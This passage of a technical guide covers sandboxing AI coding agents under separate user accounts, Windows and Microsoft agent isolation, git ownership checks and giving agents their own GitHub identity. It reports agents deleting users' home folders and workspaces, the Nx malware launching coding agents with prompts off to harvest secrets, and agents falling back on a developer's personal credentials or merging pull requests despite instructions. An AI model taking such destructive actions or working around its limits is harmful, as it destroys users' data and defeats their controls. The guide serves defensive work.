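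OpenAI had slightly narrowed this access before Wiesen's post appeared. According to the 26 February 2026 entry in the change log, which is also copied in *Commit Graph*, setup no longer gives the sandbox users read access to `.ssh`, the folder for SSH keys, or to a few other folders in the profile. Earlier that month, the developers had added a way to open folders that a task required but the sandbox users could not read. Dana can type `/sandbox-add-read-dir` and the folder's path to give them read access for the rest of the session.

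A larger change came with permission profiles, which were still in beta in mid-2026. With a profile, the developer can deny reading as well as writing, and the feature works on native Windows. The following configuration, adapted from OpenAI's examples, limits Codex's commands to the project, temporary folders and the system files that common tools need:

```toml
default_permissions = "invoices"

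[permissions.invoices]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

This comes much closer to the Linux arrangement, where `agent` starts with no access to Dana's home folder. Dana could also add a pattern that denies access to every `.env` file in the project. On Windows, Codex looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, and she may have to limit how many folder levels it searches. Any `.env` file below that limit would remain readable.

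Codex normally uses its older settings unless she or her company's administrator selects a profile. It ignores her chosen profile if a configuration file still contains the old `sandbox_mode` setting.

### Failed setups and checking the user

Codex's documentation calls the version with separate users `elevated` because its setup needs administrator rights, though the commands themselves run with fewer permissions than Dana has. The original prototype remains available as a fallback called `unelevated`.

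The fallback exists partly because company laptops often block the steps that `elevated` needs. OpenAI says setup can fail because someone declines the administrator prompt, or because company policy forbids new local users or firewall changes. Even when setup succeeds, commands can fail with Windows error 1385, which means that policy denies the sandbox user the type of login it needs. The developer then has to ask IT to grant that login right, and can use `unelevated` in the meantime.

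On Windows, Codex writes permission entries into the ACLs on the developer's disk. This can take a long time in a large project, and it makes the rules harder to change than on a Mac, where Codex can generate a new rule file for the system's sandbox. Moving the project to another folder can also stop the Windows sandbox from working until the developer runs the setup again.

If Codex cannot finish the `elevated` setup, it may switch to `unelevated`. Commands then run as Dana again, with only the environment variables to discourage network use. A developer who chose `elevated` should check which user her commands run as.

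One tester reported a related problem in *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, a GitHub discussion in which OpenAI's developers asked for help with an early version. He had configured the `elevated` sandbox, but commands could still write outside his project. He blamed `unified_exec`, an alternative way for Codex to run commands, and warned that switching it on can change the user or token under which they run. He advised having Codex run `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, and then try to create a file outside the project. Both checks take only a few seconds. This is one person's diagnosis of experimental software, and `unified_exec` is off by default on Windows, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

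Dana needs both results. With `elevated`, `whoami` should print a sandbox user's name. With `unelevated`, it prints `dana` even when the restrictions work, so only the attempt to write outside the project can reveal a failure.

### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft has added separate accounts for agents to Windows, at first for general office tasks. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes their use in Copilot Actions, a preview feature in which an AI system clicks, types and scrolls through apps to organize files or send emails. Each agent gets its own account and works in an agent workspace. In the first preview, the workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent can use apps in the background while the user keeps working.

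The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

An agent account has limited access to Dana's profile folder, where it can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview builds, Windows granted an agent read and write access to these folders whenever the feature was on. Since an update in December 2025, Windows has required Dana's consent, and she can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. Her choice applies to all six folders together. The agent can also use any app available to all users and any folder open to every authenticated user.

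These folders suit office work better than programming. Dana's project in `C:\Users\dana\invoices` is outside them, so she would have to share it with the agent separately or move it. If she moved it to Documents, an agent with permission to edit the project could also change her tax return. Codex would prevent that change but would let the agent read the file by default. Cloud credentials and SSH keys usually sit in the profile outside the six folders, where Microsoft's agent account cannot read them unless someone grants it access.

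| | Codex, `elevated` sandbox | Microsoft's agent accounts and workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Two, one with and one without network access | One for each agent |
| What runs there | The agent's commands, while the harness runs as the developer | The agent's work in apps and files |
| Desktop | A private desktop by default | A separate session with its own desktop |
| Reading in the profile folder | Most of it by default, less with a permission profile | Six folders, with consent |
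| Writing in the profile folder | The project and any folders the developer adds | The same six folders, with consent |
| Administrator's part | Approves the setup | Turns the feature on for the whole computer |
| Status | Recommended sandbox for Codex on Windows | Preview, as of December 2025 |

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents*, published on 2 June 2026, announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that lets developers define what an agent may access and has Windows enforce those limits. One of its options, session isolation, runs the agent in its own session under a separate user account. The account can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service. Windows attributes everything the agent does in the session to that account, which would give administrators a record that separates the agent's actions from the human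 user's. The first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop.

For coding agents, however, Microsoft suggests process isolation, which restricts a process's access to files and network addresses within the developer's own environment. It is lighter and keeps editing and testing fast, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, already uses it. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the coding agent likewise runs in the user's session, and tags on its processes and tokens, rather than a separate account, identify which actions were the agent's.

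MXC is still too immature to replace a separate user account as a protection. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* quotes a warning from the project page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It also reports that developers could not yet specify forbidden paths on Windows.

OpenAI has nevertheless begun to build MXC into Codex. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one Codex developer's commits, shows that in September 2026 he added `mxc` as a third sandbox setting, along with an option, off by default, to prefer it where Windows supports it. MXC cannot let a command accept connections from the laptop without also letting it connect to services running there, so a command that uses Codex's managed network access under MXC could reach, for example, a test database that Dana has left running.

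## What does a separate user protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A separate user keeps the agent out of files and processes the developer hasn't shared with it. It does little to protect what she has shared, and on its own it doesn't limit the agent's network access. On Dana's Linux laptop, the agent runs as `agent`, and both she and the agent can write to `/srv/invoices`, so how well she is protected depends on the harm.

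### Harms inside and outside the shared folder

Secrets in Dana's home folder get the best protection. If the folder is closed to other users, neither the agent nor any program it starts can open her SSH keys, browser profile or cloud credentials, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to try. This also keeps those secrets from the company that runs the model, because the agent can't read them. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the files the agent does read go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

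The closed folder also prevents the agent from deleting Dana's personal files. If any user can write to her backup drive, though, the agent could still delete the backups.

A separate user doesn't protect the shared workspace, because the agent needs write access there to do its job. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a post on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the agent to package a starter set of notes for release. The agent wrote and ran a script that emptied its output folder before copying anything into it, and the default output folder was the one the user worked in every day. The user lost daily notes, projects and the `.git` folder that held their history. An agent running under a separate account could still have deleted these files if the user had shared the folder with that account. Dana could lose her commits in `/srv/invoices`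 the same way unless she keeps a copy somewhere the agent can't write, such as a clone in her home folder.

The agent's user has the same network access as Dana. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other, because an agent with an open network can send out any secret it finds, and an agent with open files can find a way around the network limits. A separate user roughly provides the file limits. The agent cannot send out Dana's SSH keys because it cannot read them, but it can send out the invoice project's source code and any customer data in the tests. Dana can add a firewall rule for the agent's UID, as Codex does for its offline user on Windows.

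Services on the laptop are easy to overlook. Developers often run a test database, a notebook server or an admin page that accepts any connection from the same machine without a password. Such a service usually can't identify which user has connected, and it runs with the permissions of whoever started it. If Dana has left a notebook server running, the agent may be able to read her files through it. She can protect these services with passwords, or have them listen on a Unix socket, a connection point in the file system with ordinary file permissions. On a rented cloud machine, she should also check the provider's metadata service, which may give the machine's cloud credentials to any local process that requests them.

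A separate user doesn't limit what the agent can do with a credential that Dana gave it on purpose. Only the credential's permissions limit the damage, so the agent should have a token that gives access to very little.

### Groups, open files and copied credentials

Some mistakes restore the access that the separate user removed. The worst is to let `agent` become root, which membership in the `sudo` group usually allows. Membership in the `docker` group is a less obvious route to the same access. Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own view of the file system but share the host's kernel. Members of the group can have Docker's background service start a container. That service normally runs as root and can open any folder on the laptop to the container, so membership amounts to administrator rights. An agent that needs containers for its tests can use rootless Docker, or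 the similar tool Podman, under its own user.

World-readable files are a smaller leak but a more common one. Many programs create files with mode `0644`, which does no harm inside a closed home folder but lets the agent read them anywhere else. Likely places are `/tmp`, a second drive, a web server's folder under `/var`, and old database dumps in `/opt`. Dana can check all of this from her own account:

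```
id agent
sudo -l -U agent
sudo -u agent -i find /home /srv /opt /var /tmp -type f -readable
```

The first command lists the agent's groups and the second its `sudo` rights. The third prints every file the agent can open in those folders. It also prints many "Permission denied" errors, which show where the agent is denied access. Replacing `-readable` with `-writable` finds the files the agent can change.

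Copied credentials are the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because a developer who copies her configuration files to the agent's account so that her tools work there may copy an npm token or a cloud login with them. ExCL's *Claude Code and Codex*, guidance for researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists folders never to expose to an agent's container: `.ssh`, `.aws`, `.kube`, `.docker`, `.config/gcloud` and `.gnupg`. The list works equally well for an agent's home folder. Docker's agent sandbox blocks a similar list and adds `.netrc`, `.npm` and `.cargo`, where several common tools keep logins.

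### When Dana runs what the agent wrote

Code that the agent writes gets Dana's permissions when she runs it herself. If the agent changes a build script and Dana later runs `make` in her own terminal, the script runs as her user and can read her SSH keys. The agent's separate account doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the processes that run under that account.

A build script is the plainest example, and tests are another. Other project files run without anyone deciding to run them. Git hooks run when Dana commits or merges, and some editor settings start a task when she opens the folder. Coding agents have such files too. If Dana sometimes starts Claude Code as herself in the same project, it loads commands and tool settings that the other session may have written. Claude Code first asks whether she trusts the folder, but until September 2025 the question did not make clear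 what she was agreeing to. According to GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), answering yes allowed Claude Code to execute files in the folder without asking again.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta tool that wraps a whole agent process in operating-system restrictions, blocks some of these writes by default. At the top level of the project, it blocks changes to `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, shell startup files, `.mcp.json` and two folders of Claude Code settings. On a Mac, the runtime checks each write as it happens. On Linux, it builds its list of blocked paths once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or clones during the session. Anthropic recommends reviewing the writable folders after every unattended run. No such list can include build scripts and tests, because editing them is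 part of the agent's job.

Dana can't reproduce even this short list with file permissions in a shared repository. To commit, the agent has to create and replace files in `.git`, and a user who can do that can also replace `.git/config`, whatever that file's mode. She can't let the agent commit there and also prevent it from changing git's settings.

Separate clones solve this part of the problem. Git doesn't transfer hooks or a repository's local settings when it fetches commits, so only the project's tracked files reach Dana's copy, and she can read the changes before she runs anything. She then relies on her review for protection, and that review will be weak if the agent has changed forty files or added a dependency with thousands of lines of code.

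Dana can also run the project as `agent`, even when she is the one testing it. *Running Claude Code as yourself* includes a wrapper script for this. The developer points his editor's "run" and "debug" buttons at the wrapper, so the application starts under the agent's user while the editor stays under his own. This is probably the most useful habit for anyone with a shared workspace, as long as the wrapper starts with a clean environment. The application and its tests then run as `agent`, but the editor still reads the project's settings as Dana.

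### Git's ownership check

Git has had a partial defence against this kind of attack since April 2022. When someone runs a git command, git looks for a repository in the current folder and then in each folder above it. The repository's settings can name programs for git to run. On a Windows or Linux machine with several users, an attacker could therefore create a `.git` folder in a shared location and wait for someone else to work below it. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) gives the example of a file at `C:\.git\config` on Windows, which would affect git commands run outside any other repository. LWN's *Git security fixes released* explains that the victim didn't need to type a git command, because command prompts that display git information run `git status` automatically.

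Since the fix, Git has by default refused to read the settings or run the hooks of a repository that belongs to another user. A user can make exceptions by listing folders under `safe.directory` in her own configuration, but Git ignores that setting in the repository's configuration.

The check considers who owns the repository but not who can write to it, so its results in the shared workspace may surprise Dana. She created the invoice repository, so `/srv/invoices` and its `.git` folder belong to her. When `agent` runs `git status` there, git refuses until the agent's configuration lists the folder. That exception adds no risk for Dana, because it only makes the agent's user trust her files. When Dana runs `git status`, the command runs normally, although the agent can write to the same `.git` folder and could have just changed its settings. If the agent had created the repository, git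 would have refused to run for Dana, which would have been a useful warning.

Most people then add the exception, because the error message suggests it. Bjarmason, a git developer, described the risk on the project's mailing list. Once a user has exempted a shared repository, someone else can add the `core.fsmonitor` setting, which names a program for git to run when it looks for changed files, and git won't warn the user again. He suggested a small shell function that turns off that setting for every git command. The function covers only that setting, and hooks would still run.

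Some users set `safe.directory` to `*`, which turns the check off for every folder. According to Git's *setup*, the change that introduced this option, people with long lists of shared repositories found it tedious to add each one. Containers were a harder case, because the user inside a container is almost always different from the owner of the files outside. If Dana sets `*` in her own configuration, she loses the original protection. Git will then follow the settings in a repository that the agent has left in `/tmp` or in any folder above the one where she is working, and her shell prompt may trigger this when she changes folder. The Psychoinformatics knowledge base, which supports users of the research data tool DataLad, calls an entry in `safe.directory` "essentially a declaration of trust" and advises against the wildcard. Setting `*` in the agent's configuration is much less risky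 for Dana.

In the mailing-list thread *Limitations of ownership checking fox for CVE-2022-24765*, Maitin-Shepard objected that ownership was the wrong test. `git status` remains unsafe in any folder with untrusted contents, even one the user owns, so he thought the real remedy was to stop running it automatically. He knew of no other tool that decides whether to trust a folder by its owner. The editor Emacs and direnv, a program that loads settings for each folder, instead keep a list of what the user has approved. He is right about Dana's shared repository, since the dangerous changes would be in a folder she owns. The check still protects her from repositories the agent creates elsewhere.

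Separate clones on the same laptop need some care too. When Dana pushes to a folder path such as `/home/agent/invoices`, git both sends and receives under her user. One contributor to the Git mailing list's *Git clone reads safe.directory differently?* (2024) noted that this would run the other repository's hooks as the person pushing. In a message mirrored in *Commit Graph*, a git developer calls cloning from such a path "inherently unsafe" when the source belongs to someone else, because that user can swap files while git is copying them. Dana avoids both problems by fetching over SSH from `agent@localhost`, so that the part of git that reads the agent's repository runs as `agent`.

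A fetched commit can also contain a bare repository (one without working files) in a subfolder. Dana owns the files in her clone, so the ownership check does not help. Setting `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` makes Git ignore such repositories unless she names one in the command.

### A deleted home folder

In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reported that on 13 August 2025, Cursor's agent ran a command to delete the user's entire home folder while helping to fix a web demo on a Mac. According to the report, the user had not typed the command and saw no request for confirmation. macOS protections blocked some of the deletions, but the user lost personal documents and configuration files outside the project and had no Time Machine backup. Cursor did not dispute the account, which comes from one person, and recommended running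 commands automatically only in an isolated environment, or limiting the agent to a list of permitted commands.

A separate user would very likely have saved the documents. The command used `~`, which the shell replaces with the current user's home folder, so it would have deleted the agent's home instead. If the command had spelled out the developer's folder, file permissions would have blocked it. The agent's home might have held a day's unpushed commits, which would have been lost.

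However, this developer could not simply have switched users. Cursor is a desktop editor, and an agent built into an editor normally runs as the user who opened it. The developer would have needed an agent that runs in a terminal, or an editor connected to the second account over SSH.

Docker, which offers a competing form of isolation, describes a similar case that Mike Wolak reported to Anthropic in October 2025. Claude Code had started deleting from the top of the file system on his Ubuntu installation, which ran under WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which belonged to root, but every file that belonged to his user was lost. If the agent had run under its own user, the same ownership rules would have protected his personal files. In WSL2, this protection covers only files inside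 Linux. By default, every Linux user there can access the Windows drives with the Windows user's permissions, so a second Linux user would not protect a Documents folder in Windows.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects that developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. These stayed available for about four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident. Installing one of them automatically ran a script that searched the machine for credentials and published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. According to Datadog Security Labs, the first phase of the leak exposed more than 2,000 unique secrets.

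According to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, the script collected environment variables, SSH keys, npm tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and requested the login token from GitHub's `gh` tool. It also looked for installed coding agents, started them with permission prompts turned off, and instructed them to list files that might hold secrets. Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make private repositories public.

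If Dana's agent had run `npm install` that evening as `agent`, the script would have had the agent's permissions, and so would any coding agent it started. The script could not have opened Dana's SSH keys, npm token or wallet. It would have taken whatever was in the agent's home folder and environment, probably including the login for the model provider. It also searched `/etc`, `/var` and `/tmp`, so world-readable files there would have been exposed. According to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the maintainers' security advisory, the script also added a shutdown command to the victim's shell startup files. Here it would have changed the agent's startup files instead of Dana's, and the command would have failed because `agent` has no `sudo` rights.

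The attackers' next steps would have depended on which GitHub token, if any, was in the agent's account. The code that Kurmi published attempts the upload only if it has found a token. Without one, this script could not have sent out what it found, although a script that used its own server could have. If the account had held a copy of Dana's token, the script would have published the agent's secrets under her name, and the second wave could have reached every private repository that she can access. A separate user would not have prevented this. A filter that lets the agent contact only approved websites might not have helped either, because the data went to GitHub, which most developers would have approved.

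The separate user would also not have protected Dana if she had triggered the installation herself, which she could have done unknowingly. According to OSV's copy of the advisory, Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. Some people who had no Nx projects lost credentials by opening their editor during those hours. The script could also have run as Dana if the agent had updated the list of dependencies in the shared workspace and she had then run `npm install` there. To be protected in that case, she would have had to both install packages and run the project as `agent`.

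### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Developers who find these gaps too wide have several alternatives, and can combine most of them with a separate user.

| | Files | Network | Kernel | Return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user | Closes the developer's private folders but not world-readable files | Same as the developer's, unless a firewall rule names the user | Shared | Open in a shared workspace, narrower with two clones |
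| Per-command sandbox | Limits what shell commands can write, while the agent's other tools stay outside it | Approved sites only, through a proxy | Shared | Open through project files, though some sandboxes block git hooks and settings |
| Container | Shows only the folders that the developer mounts | Depends on the container's settings | Shared with the host on Linux | Open if the project is mounted with write access |
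| Virtual machine | Has its own disk, plus any folders that the developer shares | Depends on the machine's settings | Its own | Open if the project is shared, narrower if only commits leave the machine |

The table's per-command sandbox, which is built into Claude Code, controls network access much better than a separate user does, but it covers only part of the agent. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and Claude Code's hooks still run directly on the developer's machine. A separate user covers all of these because every process the agent starts has the same UID. Running the sandbox inside the separate user's account therefore gives Dana both kinds of protection, and SandVault does something similar on the Mac.

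Unlike a separate user, which can read any file that nobody has closed to it, an agent in a container can read only what the developer has put there. ExCL recommends mounting only the current repository, giving the container its own home folder, and adding reference data as read-only. Its container also lets the agent submit jobs to the laboratory's cluster, so the limits on those jobs matter as much as the limits on the container. Every service the agent can reach from the container, whether a scheduler, a database or Docker itself, needs the same scrutiny.

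An agent in a virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker argues that the worst an agent can do in Docker's sandbox, a small virtual machine, is destroy a workspace that the developer can recreate from the repository. But the developer can recreate only work that she has already committed and copied elsewhere. An agent in a virtual machine can damage uncommitted edits in a shared project folder just as easily as one running under another user account.

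None of the alternatives closes the return path while the agent can write to files that the developer later runs. Cloud sessions come closest, since the agent works on a remote machine and its changes come back as commits. Anthropic's version also keeps the real GitHub token outside that machine. A proxy checks each git request, for instance to confirm that it pushes only to the agreed branch, and then attaches the token, so a script like the one in the Nx attack would not find the real token there.

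Claude Code has an option that switches off its permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Anthropic doesn't list a separate user, but some developers, including the one at Illuminated Computing, rely on one when they switch the prompts off. The advice seems right for an agent that runs unattended with an open network. A separate user with a firewall rule, a separate clone and no valuable tokens gives much of the same protection, but Dana has to set these up herself.

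### A shared kernel in 2026

Dana's programs and the agent's run on the same kernel. If a process exploits a flaw in that kernel and becomes root, running as a separate user no longer restricts it. The same is true of flaws in `sudo` and other programs that run with root's permissions on behalf of ordinary users.

Administrators have usually treated such flaws as most urgent on servers where strangers can log in. On a personal laptop, only malware could exploit them, and turning a published flaw into a working attack took uncommon skill. The most capable models of 2026 can do much of that work, so attackers can move faster after a flaw becomes public, and a coding agent that has followed hostile instructions may be able to attempt the attack itself. Dana should therefore treat `agent` as an untrusted person with an account on her machine and install security updates within days.

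Options that share the host's kernel still differ in how well they protect it. A process under a separate user can make nearly all the kernel requests that Dana's programs can. Containers usually block some of those requests, and bubblewrap, the Linux tool behind Claude Code's sandbox, also prevents programs from gaining root's permissions through `sudo` and similar programs. Adding either to a separate user leaves less code in which a flaw could help an attacker. To get from a virtual machine to its host, an attacker would normally need another flaw, in the software that separates the two, and that software exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. Docker on a Mac runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a flaw in the Linux kernel would not by itself give an attacker access to the Mac.

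Dana can reasonably use a separate user on an up-to-date laptop for supervised work on her own project. A virtual machine is a better choice when a highly capable agent runs unattended, or when it works on code from people she doesn't know. She still has to decide what to put in the virtual machine, because an agent there with her GitHub token and live project folder could easily do more damage than one running as a separate user with access to neither.

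## How does an agent get its own git name and GitHub account?

An agent that runs as a separate operating-system user still appears on GitHub as Dana if it pushes with her token. She can instead give it a machine user (an ordinary GitHub account registered for a program) or a GitHub App (a registered program with its own permissions). Changing only the name in its commits takes a minute but doesn't affect what the agent can do.

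### The name in the commit

Git reads four environment variables when it records a commit. Dana can set them for a single command:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_NAME="dana-bot" \
GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL="dana+bot@example.com" \
GIT_COMMITTER_NAME="dana-bot" \
GIT_COMMITTER_EMAIL="dana+bot@example.com" \
git commit -m "Fix rounding in invoice totals"
```

According to Git's manual for `git commit`, these variables override the configuration. If one is missing, git looks for the matching `author.*` or `committer.*` setting and then for `user.name` or `user.email`. So if Dana sets only the two author variables, the commit names the bot as author and Dana as committer.

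This order matters in a shared repository. If the user `agent` has the bot's name in its own git configuration but `/srv/invoices/.git/config` still contains Dana's, the agent's commits will carry Dana's name, because a repository's settings override a user's general settings. The environment variables override both.

*Agent Identity for Git Commits* puts the variables in a rules file that the agent reads at startup, with an instruction to type them before each commit, so the name is right only when the model follows the instruction. In Mux, a coding-agent tool from Coder, users store the variables as project secrets, and Mux sets them whenever the agent runs git. This is more reliable, although the agent can still override them for any one command.

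None of this grants or removes access, because file permissions and GitHub's credential check both ignore the name.

### Machine users

To create a machine user, Dana signs up for a second GitHub account, say `dana-bot`, with a different email address. She then gives the account access to the repository and creates an SSH key or a token for it.

A human has to register the agent's GitHub account. GitHub's terms of service, effective 27 April 2026, forbid accounts registered by bots but permit a "machine account" if a human sets it up, accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct a machine account, but it may perform only automated tasks. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

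That limit rules out a free account for every agent or every repository. In the forum thread *Machine user flagged and hidden after creation*, one person replied that a single automation user is common but creating many breaks the terms. Another user, who had created many accounts to limit access to repositories, then reported that all of them had been flagged.

How much Dana can limit the account's access depends on who owns the repository. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, a collaborator on a personal repository always gets read and write access. An organization (a shared GitHub account for a team) can give a machine user read-only access, which suits an agent that only reviews code.

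Coder recommends a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope because it is easier to configure than the newer fine-grained kind. This scope gives full control of the private repositories that the account can reach, which would be far too much on Dana's own account but is more reasonable on a machine user with access to one repository. Even then, anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires. GitHub's *Keeping your API credentials secure* recommends selecting the fewest permissions needed and setting an expiry date.

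An SSH key is the other common credential. *Agent Identity for Git Commits* creates one without a passphrase, so the agent can use it unattended, and tells git to use it with `GIT_SSH_COMMAND="ssh -i ~/.ssh/agent_key -o IdentitiesOnly=yes"`. Without `IdentitiesOnly=yes`, SSH may offer one of Dana's keys first, and GitHub would then accept the push as hers. The agent also needs a token to open pull requests with `gh`.

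A machine user may cost money in a paid organization. GitHub's terms limit a paid organization to the number of personal accounts its subscription allows, and GitHub's enterprise software licence defines a "User" as a person or a machine account. If ten developers each register a bot, their team could be paying for twenty seats.

A deploy key is an SSH key attached to one repository instead of an account, so it avoids the seat and the second registration. However, GitHub warns that a deploy key with write access can do anything an organization member with admin access can. The key also has no expiry date and keeps working after the person who added it loses access to the repository. GitHub recommends an App instead.

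### From a private key to a one-hour token

Dana registers a GitHub App on a settings page, chooses its permissions and installs it on the repositories it needs. The app has no password, so nobody logs in to it. If she calls it `dana-agent`, its actions appear under the name `dana-agent[bot]`.

The App proves its identity with a private key, which Dana downloads as a `.pem` file. A script needs four steps to turn that key into something the agent can push with:

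1. It writes a short text called a JSON Web Token (JWT), which contains the App's ID, the time of issue and an expiry time. GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* limits the expiry to ten minutes ahead and recommends setting the time of issue 60 seconds in the past, in case the two computers' clocks differ.
2. It signs the JWT with the private key, using an algorithm called RS256. GitHub uses the App's ID to find the matching public key and check the signature.
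3. It sends the JWT to GitHub with the number of an installation, which is the App's presence on one account or organization.
4. GitHub returns an installation token, which is valid for one hour and works with both `git` and `gh`.

In the third step, the script can ask for less than the App is allowed. This request would give the agent a token for the invoice project only:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["invoices"],
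  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

If the script leaves out both fields, the token covers every repository in the installation and has all of the App's permissions. According to GitHub, a request can't add repositories or permissions beyond those.

Dana can therefore give two sessions different permissions, even if both run as `agent`. The session that fixes the invoice test gets a token for the repository containing that test, and the one that updates deployment scripts gets a token for a different repository. GitHub also requires a separate permission to edit workflows, the files that define its automated builds, so a token without it can't be used to change them.

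On 27 April 2026, GitHub began introducing a new format for installation tokens. Scripts written before 2026 may need a small repair, because programs that expect exactly 40 characters may reject the new tokens.

### The bot's numbered email address

GitHub links a commit to the App's bot only if the commit has the bot's email address, which is hard to find in GitHub's web pages. Tanna's *Getting the commit author details for a GitHub App account* works out the address for Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, as `29139614+renovate[bot]@users.noreply.github.com`.

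The number is the user ID of the bot account that GitHub creates for the App. It is easy to confuse with the App ID on the settings page, which is a different number. Dana can look up the right one with a single command:

```
gh api "/users/dana-agent[bot]" --jq .id
```

She then puts the full address in `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL` and `GIT_COMMITTER_EMAIL`, and `dana-agent[bot]` in the two name variables.

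### Choosing between the two accounts

| | Machine user | GitHub App |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of credential | A token lasts until its expiry date, an SSH key until someone removes it | An installation token lasts one hour, the private key until someone deletes it |
| Scope | The repositories the account can reach, within the token's permissions | Chosen repositories and permissions, which each token can narrow further |
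| Visible identity | An ordinary profile, such as `dana-bot` | A name marked as a bot, such as `dana-agent[bot]` |
| Cost | One free account per person, but it may use a paid seat in an organization | No seat |
| Rate limit | 5,000 requests an hour | 5,000 to 12,500 requests an hour for each installation, or 15,000 on GitHub Enterprise Cloud |

The last row concerns requests to GitHub's REST API, which scripts use to read issues or open pull requests. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, an installation's limit rises once it has more than 20 repositories or its organization has more than 20 users. All of a person's tokens share one hourly limit, so an agent that uses Dana's token could reach that limit and leave her own tools blocked for the rest of the hour. Either kind of bot account prevents this.

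A busy agent may first hit a different limit, since GitHub generally allows about 80 new comments, issues and similar items a minute, and 500 an hour.

For one personal repository, a machine user is simpler, since Dana needs only an invitation and a token. An App takes longer to set up but is better in a paid organization or for an agent that works on several repositories.

### Acting as the App or on behalf of Dana

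A GitHub App can also get a user access token, which lets it act on behalf of someone who has authorized it. If Dana's agent comments on a pull request using an installation token, GitHub attributes the comment to the App and shows it as coming from `dana-agent[bot]`. If the agent uses a user access token, the comment shows Dana's picture with a small badge for the App.

The actor listed in GitHub's audit log, which records events for administrators, also depends on the token. It is the App if the agent uses an installation token. If the agent uses a user access token, Dana is listed as the actor, according to GitHub, and only the field `programmatic_access_type`, with the value "GitHub App user-to-server token", distinguishes the agent's actions from hers. An administrator who searches for Dana's name and overlooks that field will see both sets of actions mixed together.

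A user access token has tighter limits, however. It can access only what both Dana and the App can access, and only in accounts where the App is installed. If Dana can create issues but the App can't, the agent can't either. If she loses access to a repository, the agent loses it too.

An installation token doesn't depend on any person's access. If a company installs one App on all its repositories and lets every developer direct the agent behind it, a developer might get the agent to read a repository that she cannot open herself. The agent would be a confused deputy, using the company's authority for her. For a shared agent, a user access token is safer, or the company can have a trusted program check each developer's access before requesting an installation token. For Dana's own agent, which works only on her projects, an installation token gives a clearer record. The choice of token also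 affects who counts as the author of a pull request, and so who may approve it.

### A personal setup from 2026

emlautarom1, in *Isolated agent identities for Git and GitHub*, describes an App that he uses at work to let agents create issues, write comments and open pull requests. He estimates the setup at about 25 minutes.

He names the App after himself with "agent" added and gives it permission to read and write repository contents, issues and pull requests. He lets any account install it because he also needs it on repositories that belong to organizations. Only an administrator, or someone with an administrator's approval, can install it there. GitHub recommends keeping an App private if it works only within one organization.

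On his own machine, he saves the private key under `~/.secrets` and installs a script called `gh-agent-auth`. He also gives the agent a skill, a file of instructions that it can load, which tells it to request a token before every GitHub command:

```
GH_TOKEN=$(gh-agent-auth) git push origin fix-invoice-test
```

The script reads the repository owner's name from the address of `origin`, git's default remote. It finds the App's installation for that owner, requests an installation token and prints it. It keeps the token for 55 minutes in a folder under `/tmp` that only the user running the script can open. Because any user can create files in `/tmp`, the script checks the folder's owner and permissions before using it, and makes sure it isn't a link to somewhere else.

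The resulting bot doesn't use a paid seat and cannot delete issues, even in repositories where the developer can. Dana could copy the setup, but she would want to change two things.

The script requests tokens without naming repositories, so each token covers every repository where that owner has installed the App. To limit access, Dana can install the App only on the invoice repository or change the script to request tokens for specific repositories.

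She should also check that `origin` has an HTTPS address. If it is an SSH address, the script still finds the owner and prints a token, but git doesn't use the token and pushes with whatever SSH key it finds. On a laptop where the agent runs as Dana, that key is probably hers. Over HTTPS, git uses the token only if `gh` is its credential helper, and another helper might supply Dana's saved login first.

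emlautarom1 warns that an agent may try to use the developer's real credentials if they are on the same machine, and he suggests a sandbox or hiding environment variables. In his own environment, a `gh` command without the bot's token fails on purpose, and the skill forbids the agent to fall back on personal credentials. But a coding agent often responds to a failed command by looking for another way to finish the task. If it runs as Dana, it could find her SSH keys, her saved login or a token in another project's `.env` file. The skill is only text for the model to follow, like the prompt at Bashi AI that failed to stop a session from merging pull requests.

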